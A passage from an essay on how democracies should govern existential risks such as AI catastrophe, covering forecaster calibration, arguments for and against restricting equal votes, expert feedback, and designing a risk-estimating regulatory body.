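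Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, doubt that such numbers deserve their authority. Ord has also put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. An existential catastrophe is a disaster that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not it kills everyone. Newspapers have reported the figure widely, sometimes mistaking it for the chance of extinction, but Cremer and Kemp can't see how anyone would assess its accuracy.

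One remedy is to score forecasters on related events that happen often, such as how many AI break-ins there will be next year or how soon a model will pass a difficult test. In August 2021, forecasters predicted the best AI results on four benchmarks by the following June. Two of the four results fell outside the combined forecast's 90% confidence interval, so within a year researchers could learn that the forecasters had been overconfident. But someone who predicts next year's break-ins well may not be able to predict a catastrophe, and people who disagree about the catastrophe may agree about next year.

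These proposals make voters depend on experts again. Judging by results was attractive because voters could do it without knowing how to govern. To judge a decision by the risk foreseeable at the time, they will probably need another expert's opinion. They can still check for themselves whether the government published a risk estimate, whether someone independent produced it, and whether the government then paid for the precautions that passed its own test. Those checks would expose a government that ignored its advisers but would miss a mistake that all the advisers shared.

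### Whether to give voters less say

If voters have to rely on experts anyway, a government might leave the decisions to the experts. Porter and Gibbons argue in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that the danger of existential catastrophe weakens the case for giving everyone an equal vote. They start with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it or which generation they would belong to. Rawls thought people would insist on equal political rights.

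Porter and Gibbons reply that these people would also care a great deal about existential catastrophe, since they might belong to the generation that suffers it. They would know that democratic voters are often ignorant and irrational, and that elections favour short-term benefits. They could not be sure democracy reduces the danger more than every alternative. So they would have a reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to let countries experiment with other systems, such as giving more power to well-informed citizens or choosing lawmakers by lot. Freedom of conscience and other basic rights would remain.

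One objection is that democracies usually do better than dictatorships. They are richer and less prone to famine, for example. Porter and Gibbons don't deny this, but answer that liberal rights may deserve more of the credit than elections, and that hardly anyone has tried a liberal system without equal votes. They think randomly selected assemblies with a duty to future generations are among the most promising reforms that would keep democracy, but object that these assemblies would have little power and might do worse than bodies that screened out the least informed citizens.

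The experiments would be hard to judge because, as they point out, nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe to learn which system handles it best. Suppose ten countries try a new system for 50 years and cut their yearly risk of a national catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. The chance that none of them has a catastrophe in that time would be 61%, compared with 37% under the old system, so 50 years without one would be weak evidence that the new system was safer. A global catastrophe would also destroy the countries that had chosen the better system.

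Porter and Gibbons therefore suggest comparing how well each system makes informed, long-term decisions in general. That is reasonable, but it is only indirect evidence for taking away the vote, which may be hard to undo because people who have lost the vote can't easily vote to get it back. Their rulers would also no longer fear being voted out after a disaster that the country survived.

Cremer and Kemp want to give the public more say. They object that a small and unrepresentative group, mostly based in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, has defined what counts as an existential risk. One influential definition, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, includes never reaching the highest possible level of technology. By that definition, a fair and peaceful world that lasted a billion years without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a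 nuclear war. Most people would probably disagree, and more knowledge of physics or computer science wouldn't show that they were wrong.

The same problem affects practical advice. Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the next 100 years, but Cremer and Kemp complain that he recommends research on making advanced AI safe rather than delaying or stopping its development. Someone who expects AI to bring enormous benefits may find the remaining risk acceptable, while someone content with present technology may not. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state such values openly and to study how likely a disaster is separately from how bad it would be. They also want a much wider range of people to deliberate and help decide which risks are worth taking.

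Cremer and Kemp also warn that governments use fear of catastrophe to escape democratic control. The threat of a sudden nuclear attack, for example, led the United States to let the president order a nuclear strike alone. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. Governments may use more powers when things are already going badly, so the study doesn't prove that the powers caused the extra deaths, but it counts against assuming that concentrated power saves lives.

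Both sides are partly right, because a decision about risk involves both facts and values. Ordinary citizens have as much right as anyone to say whether a cure for cancer is worth a 1% chance of disaster, but they have no special ability to tell whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%. Deliberation won't help them with that unless somebody has good evidence to show them.

### What feedback experts get

Experts don't necessarily have that evidence either. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts, concluded that expert intuition is reliable only in a regular environment where people can learn from feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. Nobody who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe has seen one, so experts get no better feedback than voters do about the catastrophe itself.

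Experts do get more feedback about the steps that might lead to a catastrophe. They can test models, read confidential incident reports and compare near misses, and this is their job, whereas a voter gains almost nothing from an evening's study. But people can misread even plentiful evidence. OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, and the unelected central bankers at Jackson Hole were reassured by 20 years of data.

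Experts also have careers to protect. An AI regulator might become too cautious, as officials had reason to be about Y2K computer repairs, or too lenient if its staff hoped to work later for the companies they regulated.

A legislature could limit these dangers by asking one body to estimate the risk, deciding for itself how much risk to accept, and having the body's powers expire after five years unless legislators voted to renew them. By the time of that vote, legislators would probably have seen no catastrophe, so they would learn more by asking how many near misses the body had found and what it had done about each.
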